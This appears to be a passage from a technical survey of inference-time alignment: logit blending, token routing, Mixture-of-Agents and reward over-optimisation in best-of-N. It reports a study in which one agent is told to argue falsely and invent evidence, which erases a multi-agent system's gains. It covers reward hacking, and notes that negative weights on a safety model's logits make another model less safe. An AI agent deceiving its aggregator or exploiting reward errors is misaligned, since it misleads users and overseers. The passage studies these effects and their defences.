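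Suppose one model, tuned for accuracy, gives the tokens "safe", "probably" and "untested" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while another, tuned to reassure patients, gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With equal weights, the blend gives 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. With a weight of 0.8 on the accuracy model, it gives 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40. Because the rule multiplies probabilities, a very low probability from any one model can nearly rule out a token. If two models give a token 0.5 and 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.02, while the ordinary average is 0.25.

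The derivation holds for whole answers, so applying the rule one token at a time is an approximation, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. To see how it can fail, suppose two models both give prefixes a and b a probability of 0.5. Prefix a has only one ending. After b, one model gives ending c a probability of 0.99 and ending d 0.01, and the other does the reverse. Any answer that starts with b is therefore very unlikely under one of the models, and the exact blend starts with b only 17% of the time. The token-by-token rule starts with b half the time, because at that step it uses only the models' probabilities for a and b, which are equal.

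When helpfulness, harmlessness and humour counted equally, the method earned 12.8% more reward than a model made by averaging the three tuned models' weights. That percentage also depends on the rewards' arbitrary zero points. Retraining on the weighted reward did better at balancing harmlessness and humour, but it requires a new training run for each weighting of the rewards.

Shi and colleagues also blended three larger models that don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. One was a 7B model fine-tuned for code, one a 13B model tuned for safety, and one a 13B model tuned on general feedback. With equal weights, the blend solved 22.0% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone (26.2% to 41.7%). With three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, the blend solved 45.1%, and 0.6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 5% for the coding model alone. A model's weight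 is therefore a poor guide to how much of its ability the blend keeps, and users have to find good weights by testing.

Weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues blended a model tuned for better answers with one tuned for safer answers, using weights of 5 and −4, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Someone who can read a safety-tuned model's logits can therefore use them to make another model less safe without training anything.

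*MPAW* combines proxy-tuning with multi-objective decoding. It steers one large model with guidance from several small models, each tuned for a different preference, and reports results close to those of fine-tuning on all the preferences at once.

### Combining several reward scores

A system can also score each objective separately and combine the scores. In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a 3B model proposes seven versions of the next reasoning step. Three adapters on a 7B model, tuned with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness respectively, then score each version. Each score is the average per-token log-ratio between the probabilities from the adapted and unadapted 7B model.

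The obvious way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, but the scale of a reward is arbitrary. In a raw sum, a score influences the ranking in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation across the candidates. Typical standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, honesty would therefore have less than a tenth of the influence. Karmakar and colleagues correct this at every step with

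normalised score = (score − mean of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven

The system then computes a weighted sum of each candidate's normalised scores, using the chosen weights, and compares the candidates in pairs. The probability that candidate i beats candidate j is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)), where μ is the combined score, σ is an estimate of its uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The full version also takes into account each candidate's fluency, as measured by the 3B model. The system ranks the candidates over several rounds of comparisons, then samples the next step at random, favouring highly ranked candidates.

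Karmakar and colleagues had an AI judge rate quality, safety and honesty, and took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Swiss-Knife scored 0.797, the unsteered 7B model 0.750, and best-of-N 0.742. Multi-objective decoding scored 0.474 because it refused two-thirds of the prompts. On 60 of the prompts, removing the normalisation lowered Swiss-Knife's score from 0.741 to 0.524, mostly by reducing honesty and quality. Safety hardly changed, as one would expect when the harmlessness score dominates.

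The comparison with the unsteered model may not measure the benefit of steering, because the 3B model writes all of Swiss-Knife's text and the 7B model only scores it. The 3B model without steering would be a fairer baseline, but the main results don't include it.

The weights also had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty rating of 0.649, while two mixed settings reached 0.694. The normalisation may contribute to this. If all seven candidates are equally honest, their honesty scores still differ slightly by chance, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes these differences as large as the gap between a truth and a lie. The uncertainty estimates don't seem to identify unreliable scores either, since shuffling them among the candidates made no measurable difference.

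Changing the weights takes no time, but generation is slow. Karmakar and colleagues measured 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model and 8.08 for multi-objective decoding.

### Training a network to set the weights

Multi-objective decoding uses the same weights for the whole answer, even if the answer moves from algebra to Python halfway through. A trained network can adjust the weights at every token. In *DLLG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this network, called a gate, reads the internal states of several specialised models, or experts, and gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1. The system then adds the weighted logits.

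To train the gate, Li and colleagues had each expert attempt about 24,000 mathematics and programming problems and checked the answers automatically. At every token of a reference solution, the gate predicts which experts solved the problem. The correct prediction is the same at every token, so the gate learns how likely an expert is to solve the whole problem, not whether it is right about the next token. The weights can still change during an answer as the text makes the type of problem clearer. In one example, the mathematics specialists had the largest weights during the early reasoning, and the code specialists had the largest weights once the program began.

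With three experts of half a billion parameters each, DLLG averaged 33.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 31.4% for the best single expert and 32.8% for averaging the experts' predictions. The trained gate is as large as one of the experts but added only one percentage point over plain averaging.

Xiong and colleagues take a different approach in FusionRoute, whose router is itself a language model. At each token, the router outputs a weight for every expert as well as its own logits for the next token. The system uses only the expert with the highest weight and adds the router's logits as a correction:

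log π(z | s) = log π_expert(z | s) + log π_router(z | s) + constant

If the expert gives the three tokens in the drug example probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the router gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the combined probabilities are 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. "Probably" has the highest combined probability, though neither model ranked it first. Each token needs one pass through the router and one through the chosen expert, although an expert that has been idle must first process the tokens added since it last ran.

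Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 example answers. One loss trains the router to predict the next token, and another trains it to favour experts that give the correct next token a high probability. The second loss applies only where the experts' most likely tokens differ, because most commas and function words don't show which expert is better.

The second stage trains the router to correct the experts by applying the DPO loss to the combined model while leaving the experts unchanged. The expert's preference between the two answers therefore enters the loss as a constant. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin by which the combined model favours the preferred answer. This factor is 0.05 if the expert alone contributes a margin of 3, and 0.88 if it favours the rejected answer by 2, so the router learns mostly from pairs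 that the experts rank wrongly. This stage mixes 100,000 preference pairs with 100,000 supervised examples, because preference training alone often made the router worse at choosing experts.

### Why choosing among fixed experts can fail

The correction also has a theoretical motivation, and Xiong and colleagues first ask when choosing among experts would be enough without it. Their global coverage assumption requires that, for every possible prefix, at least one expert's next token loses at most Δ compared with the best possible token, if an optimal policy writes the rest of the answer. A router that always finds this expert loses at most TΔ over T tokens. For this bound to guarantee a total loss of at most 1 point on a 400-token answer, Δ can be at most 0.0025.

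The assumption is demanding because "every possible prefix" includes mistakes and nonsense that no good writer would produce. A weaker version requires coverage only for good prefixes, meaning those that an optimal policy would write or that can still lead to a nearly optimal answer. It also assumes that some sequence of expert choices gives a nearly optimal answer. Xiong and colleagues prove that under these weaker assumptions, no method that only chooses among the experts can guarantee a nearly optimal answer, even if it knows the optimal Q-function along the way.

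The proof works like a combination lock. Suppose there are two experts and an answer of 20 tokens, each worth up to one point. One secret sequence of expert choices for the first ten tokens leads to almost 20 points. After any other sequence, everything the experts propose soon becomes worthless, and the answer earns about 11 points. The optimal Q-function can't be used to find the secret sequence, because it scores each token as if an ideal writer would finish the answer. An ideal writer could rescue the answer from any of these prefixes by using tokens that neither expert would propose, so both experts get the same score at every step. The router has to guess among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and it will find the right one about 0.1% of the time.

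The theorem does not strictly cover Collab, because Collab's rollouts show the reward each expert would get. But Collab would do only slightly better in this example, because each rollout follows a single expert to the end and so finds the secret sequence only when all the remaining tokens come from that expert. If the sequence is random and each expert proposes one token, Collab finds it about 1% of the time.

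In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues compare the two selection rules. Collab scores an expert's token by how well that expert would complete the answer, while FusionRoute's router is meant to score it by how well an optimal policy would complete the answer. In the 90-token example from the previous section, FusionRoute's rule would switch experts at the right time and earn all 90 points, compared with Collab's 60. In practice, the router can learn this rule only by imitating its training answers, and the argument assumes that an optimal policy wrote them.

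The router's correction avoids the combination-lock problem because it can promote tokens that no expert proposes. Xiong and colleagues bound FusionRoute's loss by T × Q_max × Δ, where Q_max is the highest possible value and Δ is now the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make the combined policy optimal. With T = 400 tokens and Δ = 0.01, the bound is four times the highest possible value, so it excludes no possible loss. A directly fine-tuned model at the same distance would have the same guarantee. The case for FusionRoute therefore depends on whether correcting an expert is easier to learn than replacing it, which only experiments can test.

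### FusionRoute's comparison with Collab

Xiong and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of three models, each with one expert in mathematics, one in code and one in following instructions. One set consists of Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters and the other of Gemma-2 models with 2 billion. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks: two for mathematics, two for code and one for following instructions. The last row, calculated from their results, shows the average accuracy when the best expert is chosen for each benchmark.

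| Method | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collab | 0.502 | 0.360 |
| Best single expert | 0.512 | 0.398 |
| FusionRoute without the correction | 0.522 | 0.384 |
| Directly fine-tuned model | 0.536 | 0.394 |
| FusionRoute | 0.566 | 0.426 |
| Best expert for each benchmark | 0.582 | 0.446 |

Collab did worse than using the best single expert for everything. With 164 to 500 questions per benchmark, each average has a standard error of about 0.011, so the difference on Llama-3 could be due to chance, but the difference on Gemma-2 is much larger. Using the same reward model to choose among whole answers also beat Collab on Gemma-2, with a score of 0.408, but not on Llama-3.

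The comparison is not entirely fair to Collab, because its reward models were trained on general human preferences, while the mathematics and programming benchmarks count only correct answers. A reward model that scores a clear explanation higher than a correct one would lead Collab away from correct answers. When GPT-4o judged the overall quality of answers to 500 general prompts, Collab beat the fine-tuned model on Gemma-2, which suggests that the reward models contributed to its weaker benchmark results. But on Llama-3, Collab did much worse than the fine-tuned model on this test too.

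FusionRoute also had the advantage of 400,000 training examples, many in the same subjects as the benchmarks, while Collab had no training. The fine-tuned model is a better comparison because it had the same data and two training stages. FusionRoute beat it by about 0.03 on both sets of models. Collab was also a rival to Xiong and colleagues' own method, and an independent team might have found better settings for it.

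On Llama-3, FusionRoute scored lower than the mathematics and code experts in their own fields, although Xiong and colleagues write that it matches or exceeds the experts. It scored 0.82 on GSM8K, compared with 0.86 for the mathematics expert, and 0.63 on the HumanEval programming test, compared with 0.66 for the code expert. DLLG also scored lower, at 33.8%, than the 35.0% that choosing the best expert for each benchmark would give. If a prompt clearly belongs to one field, sending the whole prompt to the right expert is simpler and probably works better. Switching at each token makes more sense for prompts that mix fields, but these benchmarks include few of them.

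### Merging whole answers

Response-level Mixture-of-Agents uses only the text that models generate, so it works even with commercial models. It arranges the models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, each answer the prompt. Each model in the next layer receives the prompt and all of these answers and writes an improved answer. An aggregator then writes the final answer. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, a system of open models had a win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

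Merging whole answers takes modest computation compared with Collab. A setup with two layers of three models and an aggregator, usually written 3-3-1, produces seven answers. If each is 300 tokens long, the models generate 2,100 tokens and read another 3,600 tokens of earlier answers. The user sees nothing until the first two layers finish.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* found that having the aggregator write a new answer worked significantly better than having the same model select one of the proposals. It also found that using more proposers and a more varied set of models improved the results.

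*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) questions the value of mixing different models. Its method, Self-MoA, samples several answers from one strong model and has an aggregator merge them. Self-MoA did better than mixtures of different models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on MT-Bench, another test of chat models. It also reached the top of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard when a leading model both generated and merged the answers.

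Both findings can be true, because a mixture gains variety but may lose quality. Suppose a strong model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two weaker models are each right 50% of the time, and the aggregator follows the majority. If the models' mistakes are independent, the mixture is right 60% of the time. A majority of three samples from the strong model is right 70% of the time if all three always make the same mistakes, and 78% if their mistakes are independent. The weaker models would each have to be right about 60% of the time for the mixture to reach 70%. Mixing therefore helps when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. A good aggregator can do better than a majority vote, but it too has to identify which answers are wrong.

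*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between answers as a game. Each agent generates several candidates and submits one, and another model, the principal, ranks the submissions. Over repeated rounds, each agent shifts towards candidates that it generates often and that the principal ranks highly. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with the same total number of candidates, several agents give the principal an answer at least as good as a single agent would. But the single agent in this comparison also chooses which candidate to submit. If the principal ranked all the candidates itself, as in best-of-N, it would always get the best one by its own standard, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer delegation to best-of-N.

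The proof also assumes that the agents are equally capable and that their preferences never conflict with the principal's. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that without these assumptions, an agent could submit answers that undermine the principal's goal.

### One deceptive model among seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when one agent is deceptive. They used a 3-3-1 system, which has two layers of three models followed by an aggregator, on AlpacaEval 2.0. The aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, has a win rate of 38.1% on its own, and six honest models raised this to 49.2%. When Wolf and colleagues instructed one model in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and invent evidence, the win rate fell to 37.9%, erasing the whole gain.

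The deceptive model in that test was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in the system. With a deceptive 8B model in its place, the loss was 7.0 points instead of 11.3. In a related test, the win rate fell from 48.3% with no deceptive models in the second layer to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three.

The effect was larger on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3% when one model argued against the correct answer. In this deliberately severe test, the aggregator could not see the passage, each of the other models saw only part of it, and the honest models had been given the correct answer to argue for. When the other models could read the whole passage and the aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B, one deceptive model lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%. The result therefore matters most for systems in which the aggregator must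 rely on information it cannot check.

When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive model's answer, along with its part of the passage, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points. Losing that part of the passage therefore did much less harm than including the deceptive answer. Larger aggregators resisted deception better on QuALITY, but on AlpacaEval deception lowered performance by about the same amount at every size.

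The researchers tested four defences, none of which requires knowing which model is deceptive. The simplest filter converts the answers the aggregator would receive into numerical representations, sorts them into two clusters by similarity, and discards the smaller cluster. The other defences have the aggregator vote over different subsets of the answers, cluster the results from those subsets, or show the aggregator the clusters without removing any answers.

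| Defence against one deceptive model | QuALITY accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive model | 92% | 49.2% |
| No defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Show the clusters to the aggregator | 55% | Not tested |
| Vote over subsets | 61% | Not applicable |
| Cluster the results of subsets | 80% | 50.1% |
| Discard the smaller cluster | 82% | 50.2% |

Voting over subsets gives limited protection against a deceptive answer. Three answers form seven non-empty subsets, four of which contain the deceptive one, so it wins the vote if it misleads the aggregator every time it appears.

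Discarding the smaller cluster works better and needs no extra calls to the aggregator, but it assumes that most answers are honest. If two of the three models in the last layer give similar deceptive answers, the filter will discard the honest one. It can also discard a correct answer that only one honest model found, even though getting such answers is a reason to use a varied group of models.

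## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Every method described so far steers towards a score that only estimates quality. When the score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### A rare answer that scores too high

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose a frozen model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. The reward model gives a correct answer 1 point and an ordinary wrong answer 0. But one answer in 500 is a long, confident derivation that reaches the wrong result, and the reward model gives it 2 points. Best-of-N returns such a derivation whenever at least one of the N answers contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.998ᴺ.

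| N | Chance of drawing the overrated answer | Chance of returning a correct answer | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 75% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 3% | 97% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 18% | 82% | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 14% | 1.86 |

Someone who monitored only the score would see it rise steadily up to N = 1,000. Testing the reward model on random pairs of answers might not reveal the fault either, because only 0.4% of pairs include the overrated answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most.

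The decline can start at small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the level of disagreement in real preference data. Best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16.

### Reward error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much a faulty reward model can cost. They measure the cost as regret, which is the average true reward of some better policy, the comparator, minus that of the system. Regret depends on two quantities. The first is the mean squared reward error, ε², which averages (estimated reward − true reward)² over the reference model's answers. The second is the coverage coefficient:

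C = average, over the comparator's answers, of (comparator's probability / reference model's probability)

If the comparator gives only the good answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, then the coverage coefficient C is 1 divided by the reference model's share of good answers. C is 16 if one in 16 of the reference model's answers is good, and 400 if one in 400 is, so a larger C means worse coverage.

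Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that samples answers and looks up their scores and probabilities, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With a mean squared error of 0.01, the regret is at least ¼ × √0.16 = 0.1 for C = 16, and ¼ × √4 = 0.5 for C = 400. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a regret of 0.5 is half the range. Extra computation can't remove this worst-case loss, but many systems will lose less.

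Coverage matters because ε² is an average over typical answers, so rare answers contribute little to it. Suppose one answer in 16 is good, and the reward model is wrong by 0.4 on every good answer and right on the rest. The mean squared error is then 0.16/16 = 0.01, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about every good answer.

### Why best-of-N gets worse beyond some N

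For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

C/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reward model overrates that answer, the error can count up to N times as much. With C = 16 and ε² = 0.0001, the sum is 0.84 at N = 20, 0.22 at N = 200 and 0.46 at N = 2,000.

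Even with the best possible N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the general lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046. If no answer is far more likely under the comparator than under the reference model (uniform coverage), best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

### Pessimism during decoding

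In best-of-N, the same number controls both how many answers the system searches and how strongly it favours high scores. InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It aims to sample from

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − t)/β)

where β sets how cautious the method is and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution maximises average reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, with C now measuring how well the reference model covers the new policy. The penalty therefore directly limits the quantity that lets reward errors grow.

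The algorithm first draws N answers, gives each a score r, and finds the t for which the weights max(0, (r − t)/β) average 1. It then uses rejection sampling, going through a set of N answers and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one. If it accepts none, it returns one further sample.

In the example with the overrated derivation, β = 0.3 gives t = 0.013. Ordinary wrong answers score below the threshold and are excluded. Correct answers become 3.3 times as likely, and the overrated derivation 6.6 times. The method returns a correct answer 98.7% of the time, and raising N to 1,000 or 1,000,000 doesn't change this. The sequence-level optimum from the earlier sections, which weights answers by exp(λr), is correct at most 80% of the time for any steering strength λ. At its best setting, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by almost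 19, which gives the derivation a large advantage.

The user still has to choose β. At β = 0.01 the share of correct answers falls to 79%, and at β = 0.001 the method returns only the overrated derivation. Huang and colleagues prove that the right β brings the regret down to the lower bound, up to a constant, but calculating that β requires knowing ε² and C. Still, for any fixed β, the method guarantees a level of performance that it won't fall below as N grows.

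### Results on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on the GSM8K word problems with four language models and four reward models. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers per question. Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy from the unsteered model's, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini | Phi-3-Small | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
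| OASST (1.4B) | +0.9 / −5.6 | +0.3 / −3.1 | +4.2 / −12.1 | +5.2 / −4.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +1.3 / +1.2 | +25.4 / +22.5 | +14.4 / +11.5 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +5.4 / +5.7 | +57.3 / +58.3 | +27.5 / +27.4 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +4.8 / +5.9 | +53.2 / +63.7 | +29.7 / +30.5 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N made all four language models worse, while InferenceTimePessimism avoided the loss. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as InferenceTimePessimism or better, even with thousands of candidates. Replacing OASST with a better reward model helped far more than changing the selection method.

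The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but fix N for best-of-N. They find the two perform similarly once N is well chosen. They attribute this to answers to these problems being simply right or wrong, in which case uniform coverage holds and best-of-N is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs.

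### Does the average reward matter?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026; Block also worked on the earlier paper) challenges how the theory measures success. Sriraman and Block argue that preference data show only which of two answers is better, so a "true" numerical reward may not exist. They therefore measure a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of answers wrongly, and a system by how often its answers beat the reference model's. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and in some cases the chi-squared method does far worse than the alternative they propose.

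That alternative draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. In the running example with M = 4, the overrated derivation makes up 0.2% of all answers and thus 0.8% of the top quarter, so the method is correct 99.2% of the time for any large N. With M = 1,000 it would return only the overrated derivation, so M must be chosen as carefully as β. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when users don't need performance to stay high at large N.

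The right measure depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. If a few answers could be very harmful, the average reward is the better measure, and the warnings of Huang and colleagues apply.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) also replaces the numerical reward with comparisons. It estimates how often each of N candidates beats each of the others, then computes a mixture of candidates that maximizes the worst-case win rate against any opponent. Its error bound is again the product of the preference model's error and a measure of coverage, so a wrong preference model can still lead to poor results.

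### Finding the peak in advance

Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a user who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can find the peak.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this once, before deployment. It takes answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score, and converts each reward-model score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of the answer that best-of-N selects has density N × uᴺ⁻¹, so HedgeTune can compute the average true reward at any N from this data without running best-of-N again. It then finds the N where the derivative of this average is zero. In the running example, that N is 14.5, which rounds to 15, and best-of-15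 is correct 96.6% of the time.

HedgeTune can also set the parameter μ of Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N introduced by Khalaf and colleagues. For each prompt, this method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many answers. Mixing small and large samples brings the output very close to the tilted distribution from the earlier sections, with the percentile as the reward. At the same average reward, the KL divergences of the two differ by at most 0.007. Adjusting μ is therefore enough to cover the whole trade-off between reward and drift, with no need to estimate the normalising constant.

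In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and added errors to the reward model only for the top-scoring ones. They compared ordinary best-of-N with a softer version that samples among the N answers in proportion to exp(λr). Even when only the top 5% had errors, the softer version, once tuned, earned about 10% more true reward from around N = 50. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true reward. With some of these small models, true reward showed the familiar rise and then fall as steering got stronger, and tuning found the peak. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was not to steer at all.

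HedgeTune finds one setting for all prompts. If the reward model is reliable on recipes but not on tax law, the N that is best on average may be too low for recipes and too high for tax law.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the chi-squared method is too conservative because it restrains every departure from the reference model, including departures towards better answers. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar:

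cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)

The prediction error comes from a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal state for typical answers. The network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text, so a large error signals that the reward model may be unreliable on that text too.

Yu and colleagues trained this network on answers to GSM8K questions. They then used Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST reward model on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table gives the peak accuracy over all N and, after the slash, the accuracy at N = 512.

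| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Prediction error only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse.

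Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and applying caution moved it down to 996th. They think the penalty was high because the answer ignored the required format. On benchmarks that check a final answer in a set format, preferring typical-looking text would help even if it had no effect on the reasoning.

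Accuracy depended heavily on what the small network was trained to reproduce. When Yu and colleagues trained it to reproduce a random network instead of the reward model's internal state, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Larger predictors reproduced the internal state more accurately but did slightly worse, probably because they also predicted well on unusual answers. The method can't detect a bad answer that looks typical, and it will penalise a good answer that takes an original approach.

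### Pooling several scorers

The remaining approach checks the reward model against other models. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the reference model's probability in the tilted distribution to a power α, so that an answer's weight is π₀(y | x)^α × exp(βr(x, y)). A larger α gives the reference model's probability more influence. Their method, SLOP, extends this to any number of language models and reward models. One language model writes the candidates, every model in the pool scores them, and the system chooses according to a weighted sum of the scores. SLOP sets the weights by gradient ascent on about 200 prompts with known correct answers.

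Weights can be negative, which lets the system use a scorer that is reliably wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on this test, its tuned weight β became negative, so the reward model's preference for an answer counted against that answer.

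The pool for GSM8K was four small language models, with no trained reward model. Each model's score for an answer was the average log-probability it gave to the answer's tokens. The table averages accuracy over sample sizes from 20 to 200.

| Model that writes the answers | One sample | Best version of best-of-N | SLOP, highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
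| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP improved on best-of-N by one to three points for the three weaker generators and not at all for the strongest. Pooling the scores did not make up for a weak generator, since a single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than the answers SLOP selected from any of the other models.

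How much each extra scorer adds depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyse m equally good scorers that choose between a right and a wrong answer, with a correlation η between their errors. If the average margin in favour of the right answer is 1 and its standard deviation is σ, the accuracy of the pool is

Φ( √( m / (σ² × (1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, one scorer is right 69% of the time. Four scorers with independent errors reach 84%, and sixteen reach 98%. If the correlation is 0.5, four scorers reach only 74%, and no number of them can exceed 76%.

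*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for averages of reward models. If the errors cancel on average, the true reward of the steered model approaches the best achievable value, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n for n reward models. If the reward models share a bias, the system converges on the biased preferences. Shared bias is likely because developers often fine-tune the members of an ensemble from the same base model. Putting scores on a common scale, as Swiss-Knife does, doesn't correct a shared bias either.

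The remedies differ mainly in what the user has to provide:

| Method | What the user must have | Computation for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of answers | N answers |
| Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | The same | μ + 1 answers on average |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A good value of β and the maximum possible reward | Up to 2N answers, or N if both steps share them |
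| Random choice from the top 1/M | A good value of M | N answers |
| Caution | The reward model's internal states, typical answers for training, and a penalty weight | N answers and one extra network pass for each |
| SLOP | About 200 prompts with known answers, and the log-probabilities of every language model in the pool | N answers, each scored by every model |

Lin and Zhang's gradient-based method, described earlier, is also meant to help when the reward model is wrong, and they report better coverage of good answers and more robustness to reward hacking. But its gradients come from the reward model, so they can point towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

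### Do more proposers help or hurt?

SLOP uses several models to judge answers, whereas Collab uses several to write them. The theory suggests that extra writers have two opposing effects.

Using several models can improve coverage. If a pool draws equally from m models, its coverage coefficient is at most m times that of its best member, since the best member still writes 1/m of the answers. Suppose one answer in 400 from model A is good and one in 16 from model B. An equal mixture produces a good answer about once in 31. A user who doesn't know which model is better gets good answers about half as often as with B alone, but avoids the risk of choosing A.

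Adding language models can also produce more answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Suppose the mean squared reward error is 0.01 on model A's answers and 0.05 on model B's, perhaps because the reward model's training data came from models like A. The error for an equal mixture is then 0.03. The lower bound on regret is 0.50 for A alone, 0.22 for B alone and 0.24 for the mixture, so the mixture is much better than A alone but slightly worse than B alone. These are worst-case bounds, so they show the direction of the effects but don't predict results.

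A strict selection rule can increase the harm. In the running example, a set of 16 answers from one model has a 3% chance of including the overrated derivation. If eight of the 16 come from a second model that writes such derivations in 2% of its answers, the chance rises to 16%. Collab has the same problem because it picks the highest of 20 estimates at every token, and errors in scoring unfinished answers add to it.

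The published experiments don't show which effect is larger. The target reward rose as Chakraborty and colleagues added models to Collab, but reward hacking also raises that score. GPT-4's ratings are more independent, but they cover only pairs of models. Collab's low accuracy in Xiong and colleagues' comparison could come from the reward model or from the selection rule. A direct test would add models while keeping the number of candidates fixed, and would assess quality with a measure the reward model doesn't influence, such as unit tests.

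### Choosing a reward model

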